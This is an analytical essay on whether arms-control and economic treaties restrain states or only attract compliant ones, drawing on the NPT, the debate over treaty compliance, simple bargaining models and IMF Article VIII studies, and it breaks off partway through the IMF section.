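# Do treaties restrain states or only select them? The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements on AI

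## The treaty, the objection and the meaning of selection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments concluded it in July 1968, it entered into force in March 1970, and nearly every state now belongs to it. Most members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all but a handful have kept that promise. Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty. Some think it has held back states that would otherwise have built a bomb. Others think it mostly attracted states that had no wish for one, in which case their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrains states. The same doubt would apply to any agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that governments sign and then keep.

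Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Nine states have them today, five more than in 1963, although dozens have the money and skill to build them. The researcher Bressler starts from that puzzle in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

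### What members promise

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

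These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear state get them. The others promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspection. In exchange, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to sharing equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI also commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

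The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty. Members meet about every five years to review it, and the 2026 meeting was the third in a row to close without an agreed document, after a dispute over Iran blocked the last attempt. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. They could join only as non-nuclear states, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes, so the first three would have to give up their weapons.

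North Korea is harder to classify. It joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the other members have never agreed on whether it has left, and UNODA still lists its accession. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) therefore codes it as bound from 1985 onwards. A researcher who follows that coding will record North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, as a member's failure to comply, while one who accepts the withdrawal will record it as the act of a non-member. Because so few states are outside the treaty, the coding of a single case can change a study's result.

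Three of the four undisputed non-members have nuclear weapons. Leaving North Korea aside, none of the roughly 185 members that joined as non-nuclear states does. This pattern could mean that the treaty restrains its members, but it would also appear if the three had stayed out because they wanted the bomb.

### Inspection and withdrawal

Each non-nuclear member must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agreement must cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in the state's peaceful activities, anywhere under its control. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons.

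For two decades this let governments declare some facilities and hide others. In 1991 coalition forces in Iraq, an NPT member, found a covert programme with a complete weapon design. Bressler writes that Iraq also held about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, and may have been less than a year from a test. The agency's board responded by committing inspectors to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors further powers. In 2021, when Bressler was writing, 133 countries had concluded such a protocol. The system still has gaps. For example, the IAEA largely missed the Syrian facility at Al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

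That bombing also illustrates that enforcement, whether by sanctions or air strikes, is left to other states, which may not act. Inspectors can report suspected violations, but the treaty contains no penalties.

Article X lets a member leave the treaty if it gives three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has tried to leave. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, links each attempt to the exposure of secret nuclear work. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after its undeclared plutonium work came to light, and suspended the announcement that June, just before it would have taken effect. It completed its withdrawal in January 2003, after American officials had confronted it with evidence of secret work on uranium enrichment.

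Iran could become the second state to leave the treaty. Its MPs were debating an exit in mid-November 2026 (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the MP Azizi said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision from the leadership (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

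### The objection

Sceptics accept the record but deny that the treaty caused it. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1999 that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause of it. On this view, a government first decides that it does not want a bomb, then signs because it gives up little by signing. Bressler, summarising the position for CSIS, writes that the treaty screens states rather than constraining them. Sceptics also argue that a "scrap of paper" without enforcement cannot restrain a state that believes its survival is at stake.

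Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) gives a reason to expect that most governments would not want a bomb. It traces the drive for one to "oppositional nationalist" leaders, who combine fear with national pride and are rare. On this account, the treaty seems to have contained proliferation mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits", a line from Hymans that Potter (2010) quotes in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*. Hymans also argued that if the treaty had been holding states back, there should have been far more proliferation before most states had joined it, and there was not.

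Etel Solingen reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East. Solingen found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear came before ratification, as in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Domestic politics explained these decisions better than the treaty did, because a weapons programme did not suit ruling coalitions that depended on trade, foreign investment and open markets. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons after joining the treaty.

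This last point gives the objection its force. The treaty did not stop members that wanted a bomb from trying to get one, and it had nothing to restrain in the rest. The order in which states joined also fits the objection. Potter reports that Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied accessions between 1968 and 2000 and found that states with benign surroundings signed relatively quickly, as did states for which a bomb would have been technically or economically difficult. States with more to lose by giving up the option tended to join late.

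The case has weaknesses. Potter notes that Hymans and Solingen rest it on only 13 states, too few to rule out a restraining effect at the margin. Hymans's calendar check works only if the temptation and the means to build a bomb were about as widespread before the treaty as after it. Solingen's dating has a gap too, because a government could make its decision before ratifying and still be responding to the treaty. The UN General Assembly had called for such an agreement in 1961, so governments could plan around a rule they expected. Of the four members that Solingen lists as pursuing the bomb, only North Korea got one, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty three years before it tested. Nearly all the latecomers did eventually join, and they are the states in which to look for any constraining effect.

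Still, the objection does serious damage to the two usual explanations of why states adhere. One explanation is inducement, a benefit that others offer a state for joining or staying in. In the version that Potter describes, states made a rational bargain, giving up their right to build nuclear weapons for material benefits and for the promise that others would disarm or abstain. The rival explanation is great-power coercion. During the Cold War both superpowers had strong reasons to keep their allies away from the bomb, and New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* suggests that pressure of this sort may have slowed proliferation more than the treaty's existence did. (Bressler doubts that it can be the whole story, because the treaty has outlived the Cold War by more than 30 years and France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after it.)

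Both explanations assume that a state gave up something it wanted. A state that never wanted a bomb needs neither a reward nor a threat to go without one, but it may well sign the treaty anyway to get nuclear technology and avoid its neighbours' disapproval, without changing its plans. The reward then explains why the state signed, but not why it has no bomb. So a long list of states that accepted benefits and stayed non-nuclear cannot, by itself, show that benefits lead to restraint, and a list of states that joined under pressure cannot, by itself, show that pressure does. Rewards and threats may have worked on some of these states, but the lists don't show which ones.

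### Constraint, screening and the missing number

*Constraint* means that being party to a treaty changes what a state does. *Screening* means that states already inclined to comply join the treaty and the others stay out. The *counterfactual* is what a state would have done without the treaty, or without its own membership. *Selection bias* is the mistake of crediting the treaty with a difference between members and non-members that would have existed without it. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches the rules, and it is consistent with both constraint and screening. It is especially easy when a treaty lacks *depth*, meaning that it requires little that its members would not have done anyway.

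Screening can be useful without restraining states. Kaplow (2015) argues that several screening institutions together reveal what states want, and that this information can affect international outcomes even if no institution directly changes its members' behaviour.

The gap between members and non-members splits into two parts:

observed difference = effect on members + difference that would have existed anyway

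Let *n* be the share of non-members that pursue a bomb and *m* the share of members that do. Let *m₀* be the share of those same members that would have pursued one outside the treaty. Then

*n* − *m* = (*m₀* − *m*) + (*n* − *m₀*)

The first bracket measures constraint, and the second measures what selection contributes. The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because it only subtracts *m₀* in one place and adds it back in another. Good intelligence makes it possible to count *n* and *m*, but not *m₀*, which describes things that did not happen.

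In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a companion to the earlier essay, Bressler describes two experiments that would supply it. The ideal one would rerun history without the NPT and compare each country's conduct in the two worlds. Failing that, a lottery could assign membership, so that members and non-members would be alike on average before the treaty took effect. Neither experiment is available, since leaders choose whether to join for their own reasons. The two would also measure slightly different effects. A state that lost the lottery would still have neighbours bound by the treaty, whereas in a world without the treaty its neighbours would be free as well.

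### An invented example

Suppose a treaty has 100 members, of which 10 want the bomb, and 10 states stay outside, of which 6 want it. Of the states that want a bomb, half will start a programme if they are outside the treaty and a fifth will if they are inside it. An observer would then see 3 of the 10 non-members (30 per cent) and 2 of the 100 members (2 per cent) pursuing a bomb, a gap of 28 percentage points.

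Now release the members from the treaty. Half of the 10 that want a bomb would go after it, which makes 5 programmes, and *m₀* is 5 per cent. The gap divides like this:

30 − 2 = (5 − 2) + (30 − 5) = 3 + 25

Selection accounts for 25 points of the 28-point gap and the treaty's effect for 3, so a critic is right to call the treaty mostly screening. But members would have had 5 programmes without the treaty and they have 2. Because it stopped 3 out of 5, a defender is also right to call it an important constraint. The effect is only 3 percentage points because 90 of the 100 members never wanted a bomb, and no treaty could have changed what they did.

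Taking the raw comparison at face value would instead overstate the treaty's effect. Members are 15 times less likely than non-members to pursue a bomb, but the treaty has cut their rate only by a factor of two and a half.

Several explanations fit the same counts, so the observer cannot tell which is right. In every row of the table below, 2 of 100 members pursue a bomb and 3 of 10 non-members do. As before, half of the states that want a bomb would pursue one if they were outside the treaty. The rows differ only in how many members want a bomb, and therefore in the share that the treaty holds back.

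| Members that want the bomb | Programmes they would start outside | Programmes they start inside | Programmes the treaty stops | Points due to selection | Points due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

The top row shows Betts's claim, taken strictly. The bottom row shows the view that the treaty caused the whole gap. Deciding between them requires more than a careful count of programmes. It requires evidence about what members wanted, or a group of non-members similar enough to members for comparison, which is what the statistical studies of the NPT have looked for.

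### Three kinds of member

Bressler's companion essay for CSIS approaches the same difficulty through the states themselves, and imagines three kinds of member.

Some were never interested. They join gladly, since membership leaves their plans as they were and brings technology and approval.

Other members are interested in the bomb but deterred. Such a state plans to pursue it but joins the treaty reluctantly because its allies press it, it wants access to nuclear technology, or it fears becoming an outcast. Once it has joined, inspections and the threat of punishment by other states keep it from going ahead. Inducement and coercion therefore change what these members do.

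The remaining kind of country is bound by a treaty that an earlier government ratified. Its new leaders want nuclear weapons and regret the ratification. They could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would publicly reveal their intentions to powerful states that might respond with sanctions or force. When it joined, this country looked exactly like one that was never interested in nuclear weapons. Solingen's test is whether a country decided to abstain before it ratified. By that test, this country's abstention would count as screening, even though the treaty began to constrain it years later.

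The scheme leaves out members that want a bomb, join the treaty and pursue one anyway, though Bressler's first essay lists Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as states that tried to cheat. It also does not distinguish wanting a bomb from being ready to build one. In the invented example, 10 members want the bomb. Of these, 2 go ahead despite the treaty, 3 are stopped by it, and 5 would have held off even outside it, perhaps because of the cost or for fear of losing an ally. Showing that a member once wanted a bomb therefore does not show that the treaty constrained it.

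No dataset records which states had nuclear ambitions, and asking governments does not help. A government with such ambitions has good reason to deny them, and one that never had any may still be suspected. Bressler borrows a phrase from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke and wonders whether the treaty's effect is a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no analysis of the available data can answer because the supposed cause cannot be separated from other factors. Detailed histories of particular governments might reveal more about what they wanted, though secrecy hampers historians too.

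Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic inherited the commitment nine years later. According to the United Nations account of the 2026 Review Conference, the American delegate called Iran a prolific violator that had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate said that the United States and Israel had attacked a country which "obviously had no nuclear activity". The American delegate was describing a government whose nuclear ambitions the treaty had failed to curb, while the Iranian delegate was denying that it had any. Iran has not built a bomb in more than half a century of membership, which is consistent with either description.

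## Theory: why high compliance need not mean restraint

The doubt about the NPT applies to treaties in general. Governments seem to keep most of their agreements. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in 1979 that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". In the 1990s lawyers and political scientists disagreed about what such a record proves, and drew much of their evidence from arms control.

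### The managerial school

The optimists in this dispute became known as the managerial school, because they saw non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply with their treaties. They call this an assumption because nobody can measure overall compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no formula for weighing the borders it respected against those it violated.

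They do give three reasons for the assumption. Decisions take time and staff, so a government that has adopted a rule will usually follow it rather than weigh the decision again. Officials also feel bound by treaties much as citizens feel bound by law. The third reason, which is close to the sceptics' argument, is that no state has to sign, so negotiators spend years fitting the text to what each government can accept.

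On their account, few lapses are deliberate. Some come from ambiguous treaty language. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, where it was debatable whether they complied. Other lapses happen because states are unable to carry out what they agreed to. States with nuclear technology had agreed not to sell sensitive equipment to states without the bomb, yet Iraq's weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most capable of controlling exports. Still others happen because circumstances change, or because social and economic change takes time, so judging compliance at a single moment can be misleading.

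Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They consider sanctions costly and seldom effective. They also think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, just as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

They count the NPT among the successes, but their examples involve a good deal of force. They write that American pressure in the 1970s ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan to build reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel.

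The Reagan administration's missile-defence programme is a better case for their side. The administration wanted to develop a space-based system, but the ABM Treaty, as Congress read it, forbade tests of the components. So the Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each proposed test, and the unit cleared items that were too weak to work as components. The unit's rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests. Still, the administration seems to have held back some of the forbidden work it wanted to do, which is constraint in the strict sense, though much of the pressure came from Congress.

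### Why orchestras play Haydn

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that states rarely enforce treaties. But they deny that this makes enforcement unimportant, and use a story about school orchestras to explain why.

A count of mistakes is weak evidence of how budget cuts have affected an orchestra unless it also allows for the difficulty of the music. For example, a school board member wants to know whether cuts have harmed music in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding. The orchestras in both districts make few, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler, to avoid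 embarrassing themselves.

States choose their treaties in a similar way. Few governments will spend years negotiating an agreement they expect its members to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states can keep. Chayes and Chayes had made a similar point, writing that negotiators may settle for a looser agreement when the prospects for compliance look doubtful. They considered this a reasonable way to start on a problem, whereas Downs and colleagues think it explains much of the good compliance record.

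Whaling is a clear example. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) points out that for most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect (though the Soviet Union turned out to have falsified its figures), and the whale population crashed anyway. Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed in the 1990s, their pollution fell so sharply that they met the terms of many environmental treaties without doing anything to implement them.

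### Depth and punishment

The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps tariffs at 50 per cent is deep if governments would otherwise have charged 100 per cent and shallow if they would have charged 55. Depth depends on what the treaty requires, not on whether states comply, so violations do not make a deep treaty shallow, however frequent they are.

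They then use a model of a trade agreement to show how depth and enforcement are connected. Two states each charge a tariff of 100 per cent when they have no agreement. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other responds by going back to high tariffs for a number of periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

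extra gain from cheating once ≤ treaty's benefit per period × (δ + δ² + … + δᴺ)

Here *N* is the number of periods of punishment, and δ is what a benefit one period from now is worth today, as a fraction of its full value. The model sets δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. The cheat loses about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period if punishment lasts two periods (0.95 + 0.90), and 19 times that benefit if it never ends.

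Deeper tariff cuts increase the benefit of a treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs the threat of two periods of punishment to hold. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. Beyond that point, each state would cheat, even though both would be better off if they both kept the treaty.

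The figure of 37 per cent depends on the numbers in the model, and more patient states could go further. In general, deeper agreements need heavier punishment. States unwilling to punish one another will therefore write shallow treaties and mostly keep them. An observer who looked only at the compliance rate would wrongly conclude that punishment hardly matters.

Governments may have good reason to keep the penalties light. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes a study by Downs and Rocke of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules before 1995. Governments could not predict what their own industries would demand, so they expected that they might one day have to break the rules. Severe penalties would have made an ambitious agreement too risky to sign.

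Downs and colleagues also consider trade, where the rules have grown stricter over time, perhaps the best test of their argument. When governments replaced the GATT system with the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lowered more barriers, they also took away the losing side's power to veto a ruling. The model predicts that stricter rules will come with stronger enforcement, as they did here, but a handful of trade negotiations cannot establish that the rules would have failed without it.

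### The record in arms control

Most Cold War arms treaties look shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both sides could also add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, required fewer launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that its terms allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Compliance with such limits is very little evidence of restraint, because the limits roughly matched what both governments already planned to build.

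The later treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. Neither treaty contained penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer" and that some deep agreements do seem to need little enforcement. But they question how deep these two were. They argue that measuring START against what the Soviet Union had been building takes as its baseline a political system that soon ceased to exist. They add that nobody would measure what NATO has achieved by comparing Germany's wartime and postwar behaviour.

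This reply exposes a weakness in the argument, which is that depth is defined by a counterfactual nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend beforehand, though they call both methods crude. If the estimate doesn't suit a critic, as with START, the critic can always say that the governments had changed their minds and would have disarmed anyway. Without independent evidence of what governments intended, a critic can reclassify any deep treaty that states keep as a shallow one. The claim that governments had changed their minds also fits the INF Treaty less well, since the Soviet Union signed that treaty four years before dissolving.

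A treaty without penalties may still be enforced. The political scientist Dai notes that the expectation of punishment helped secure compliance with some American-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal provisions for punishment. Either superpower could have answered a breach by building more missiles. The INF Treaty lasted three decades and ended in much this way in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

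If the theory is right, a deep treaty with weak enforcement should produce many violations. Downs and colleagues' main example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923 and limited the size of warships. They call it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions were closer to 36,000. Japan's *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Their most dramatic example, the giant Japanese battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it did notice.

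Vague wording cannot explain ships that were a fifth heavier than announced, so the managerial account explains these violations poorly. But the violations do not show that the treaty failed to restrain anyone. Judging that would require knowing how many ships, and of what size, the navies would have built without it.

Both schools sometimes claim the same success. A 1954 treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments changed the rule and required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive but easy to inspect. Compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit the easier monitoring, while Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Easier monitoring and the threat of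 detention arrived together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But owners did pay for equipment that they had strong reasons not to install, which suggests that the rule changed what they did.

### Which rules get written, and which states join

Downs and colleagues focus mainly on the rules that negotiators choose to write, while Betts and the other NPT sceptics focus on the states that choose to join once the rules exist. Both kinds of choice produce high compliance, but they distort the evidence in different ways.

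If negotiators write a rule that requires no state to change its behavior, members will comply, and non-members will behave in much the same way. Comparing the two groups correctly shows no effect, whereas the compliance rate alone would be misleading. If the rule is demanding but only willing states join, selection will bias the comparison.

The NPT shows signs of both. Its negotiators asked little of the five nuclear-weapon states, whose duty to pursue disarmament has no deadline. They asked a great deal of the other states on paper, but the treaty's depth in practice depended on the state. It was considerable for a government with a weapons programme and close to zero for one with no interest in the bomb, so a single figure for the whole treaty would average very different cases.

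Negotiators may also face a trade-off between the two kinds of selection. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of states that seldom need to break the rules could agree on deeper ones, and that this may be why large treaties tend to be shallow. They admit they do not know whether the trade-off is real.

### Costs before joining and costs of breach

Other states learn something from a state's signature only if signing exposes it to some loss, and the timing of that loss matters. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can "sink costs" by taking an expensive step at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by ensuring that they will suffer later if they back down. In a treaty, a burden that falls before joining keeps out states that don't value membership enough to bear it. A penalty for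 later breaking the treaty gives members a reason to comply.

A state can face worse consequences for breaking a treaty than for doing the same thing where no treaty exists. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the ABM Treaty. Without it, a Soviet missile-defence system would have been legal, and the United States would have responded with a system of its own or some other limited move. A Soviet system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction "across the board" and put all cooperation at risk for years.

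Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, includes both kinds of burden in one model. A state applies to join an institution. Reliable states gain a lot from cooperation and unreliable ones gain little, but the institution's members cannot tell which type the applicant is. The institution punishes cheating, but only hard enough to deter reliable states.

In an invented example, cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one, and cheating a trusting partner is worth 8 to either, less a penalty of 4. Without the penalty, both would cheat. With it, the reliable state cooperates, because 6 is more than 4, and the unreliable one still cheats, because 4 is more than 2. If joining requires no sacrifice, both join. If it requires a sacrifice of 5, the reliable state still joins, but the unreliable one stays out because it could gain only 4 by cheating. A sacrifice above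 6 would keep both out, and one below 4 might let the unreliable state in as well.

With the entry cost at 5, every member complies, partly because the entry cost keeps out the state that would have cheated despite the penalty. But the penalty also restrains the state that joined, which would have cheated without it. Proof that a treaty screens its members therefore does not rule out that it also constrains them.

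Martin finds some support for this in the history of trade rules. Former colonies could once join the GATT with almost no bargaining. Mexico agreed to terms of entry in 1979, decided not to join, and had to accept much more demanding terms six years later. Since 1995, applicants to the WTO have had to negotiate at length and make specific concessions to existing members.

The model also predicts that an institution will have many members and frequent breaches if joining imposes no burden. The NPT has many members but few breaches. This may be because Martin assumes every state would be tempted to cheat, while many NPT members have probably never been tempted.

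Inspections under the NPT fall on both sides of Fearon's distinction. A government with a secret programme must hide it or give it up before inspectors arrive, which makes joining harder. Once it has joined, inspections raise the chance that a new programme will be caught, and so raise the expected penalty for breach. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) makes a similar point about mobilising troops, which costs money whether or not war follows and also improves the chance of winning one. Strict inspections may therefore make the states they would restrain most less likely to join, while also restraining those that do.

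### How expected enforcement shapes the bargaining

Governments think about enforcement long before anyone breaks a rule. In the model that Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, sets out, two states first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then decide, year after year, whether to keep it. If either is caught cheating, cooperation ends for good. A state will keep the agreement as long as

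*r* × Δ ≤ ln [(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

In this condition, *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. The state gets *a* per year while it cheats undetected and *z* per year from the agreement, and it loses *c* per year if cooperation breaks down.

Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, *a* is 2, *c* is 1, and the two states share a yearly benefit of 1. A state that gets half of the benefit will keep the agreement as long as the other side can catch it cheating within about seven years. If it gets only a tenth, the limit falls to about four and a half years. An unequal agreement therefore needs faster monitoring, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose.

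If no available agreement meets this condition for both states, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. They may talk about how to improve monitoring, sign something vague, or not meet at all. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore mostly see cases where cheating was already manageable, and so hear little about it. Fearon cites a study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn that found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the talks. Such findings had encouraged the managerial school, but they leave out the agreements that nobody tried to negotiate.

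Fearon also argues that states can take longer to reach an agreement when they care more about the future. Political scientists had generally thought that such states cooperate more easily, because the threat of losing future benefits deters cheating. Fearon agrees that this makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. In one example, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest case the model allows, they take a year on average to agree. If they discount the future by 5 per cent instead, they take two years.

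The result depends on there being only two possible agreements, so that each side waits for the other to give in. When states can split the difference, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, as Fearon concedes. But in trade talks, each side often does seem to wait for the other to give in. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to run out.

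### Three states and one treaty

A small invented model combines these ideas. A treaty forbids some act. Joining is worth 2 to a state, and a member that commits the act loses 5. The act is worth *v* to a state, which commits it only if doing so leaves it better off. After states decide whether to join, *v* has a 1 in 4 chance of rising by 4, perhaps because a neighbour has become more threatening.

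State A starts with *v* at −5. If *v* rises, it reaches only −1, so A would never commit the act. A joins the treaty, receives the benefit and behaves as it would have outside.

State B initially values the act at −1. Outside the treaty, it would commit the act only if that value rose to 3, which gives it an expected gain of 0.75. The treaty's benefit of 2 exceeds this, so B joins. If the value then rises to 3, the penalty of 5 deters B from committing the act. The treaty therefore prevents a quarter of an act on average.

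State C starts at 3 and would commit the act in any case. Outside the treaty, its expected gain is 4, the average of 3 (three times in four) and 7 (one time in four). As a member, it would refrain when the act is worth 3. When the act is worth 7, it would go ahead and gain 2 after the penalty, which is worth 0.5 on average. Joining would therefore reduce C's expected gain from the act by 3.5. This is more than the benefit of 2 from joining, so C stays out.

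At this point both members comply, and the only non-member commits the forbidden act. The gap between members and non-members is 100 percentage points, but by the equation given earlier, the treaty accounts for only 12.5 of those points.

If the benefit of joining rises to 4, C joins but complies only three times in four. If the benefit stays at 2 but joining carries a burden of 1.5, the net benefit is 0.5. That is less than the 0.75 that B gives up by joining, so B stays out and only A joins.

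| Net benefit of joining | Members | Members' expected compliance | Forbidden acts prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | A and B | 100% | 0.25 |
| 4 | A, B and C | 92% | 1 |

The treaty restrains states most in the version with the lowest compliance rate. The larger inducement brings in a state that the penalty deters most of the time, though that state occasionally violates the treaty. A government that judged the treaty by its compliance rate would prefer either of the other two versions, including the one that changes nothing.

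Heavier penalties do not always help either. If the penalty for breach were 8 instead of 5, C would never break the rule as a member, but it would join only for a benefit of more than 4, up from 3.5. With a benefit of 3.75, C would therefore join under the lighter penalty but not under the heavier one.

The model makes simplifying assumptions, including that the value of the act does not depend on what other states do and that a member cannot escape the penalty by withdrawing first. NPT members can withdraw, so the treaty restrains a state like B only if withdrawing also carries a penalty.

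Even in this simple world, an outsider couldn't tell A from B without knowing when the value of the act had risen, which happens one time in four. And once the larger benefit has led C to join, there are no non-members left to compare them with.

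## Statistical tests on one rule of the International Monetary Fund

To tell constraint from screening, researchers need a treaty that many states have joined and many have not, with good records of what both groups did. A foreign-exchange rule in Article VIII of the agreement that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meets these conditions. It obliges the states that accept it to let their residents pay bills abroad. Four studies published between 2000 and 2009 used this rule to test whether a legal promise changes what governments do, and their conclusions differed.

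### Why this rule became the test case

Importers often need foreign currency to pay their suppliers. A government that is short of foreign currency may ration it, or refuse to release it for purchases it considers unimportant. Article VIII forbids such restrictions on current payments, which include payments for goods and services, interest, dividends, tourist spending and money sent home to relatives. Governments can still control movements of capital.

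Many of the IMF's founding members were not ready to give up their restrictions at once. Article XIV, a "transitional" arrangement with no time limit, therefore let members keep them until they chose to accept Article VIII. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a member had about a 25 per cent chance of accepting within five years of joining the Fund and a 50 per cent chance within 31 years.

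This slowness helps researchers because for decades the IMF had many signatories, as the studies call states that have accepted Article VIII, and many non-signatories. The Fund also reported every year which members restricted payments, whether or not they had signed. It offered no direct reward for signing and rarely punished violations, so a difference in behaviour between the two groups would be hard to attribute to inducements or IMF penalties. A state also cannot withdraw its acceptance, so it is clear which states are bound, whereas North Korea's status under the NPT is disputed.

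Signatories also break the rule often enough for researchers to study when they break it. Thirty-eight members had never broken it by 1997. But the Dominican Republic had restricted payments in every year from 1967 to 1997 while bound by Article VIII, and El Salvador had done so in 87 per cent of those years.

### A first estimate

Simmons argued that a government that signs stakes its reputation. Investors and traders cannot be sure that a government which has opened its payments will keep them open. Once it has signed, any later restriction breaks a promise, and foreigners may then be less willing to do business in its country. On this account, markets enforce the rule, so the IMF has little need to.

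In the data that Simmons assembled, non-signatories restricted payments in 1,326 of 1,746 yearly observations (76 per cent), and signatories did so in 350 of 1,354 (26 per cent). This raw gap of 50 points is the *n* − *m* of the earlier equation. Some of it must arise because states with healthy economies find it easier both to sign and to do without restrictions.

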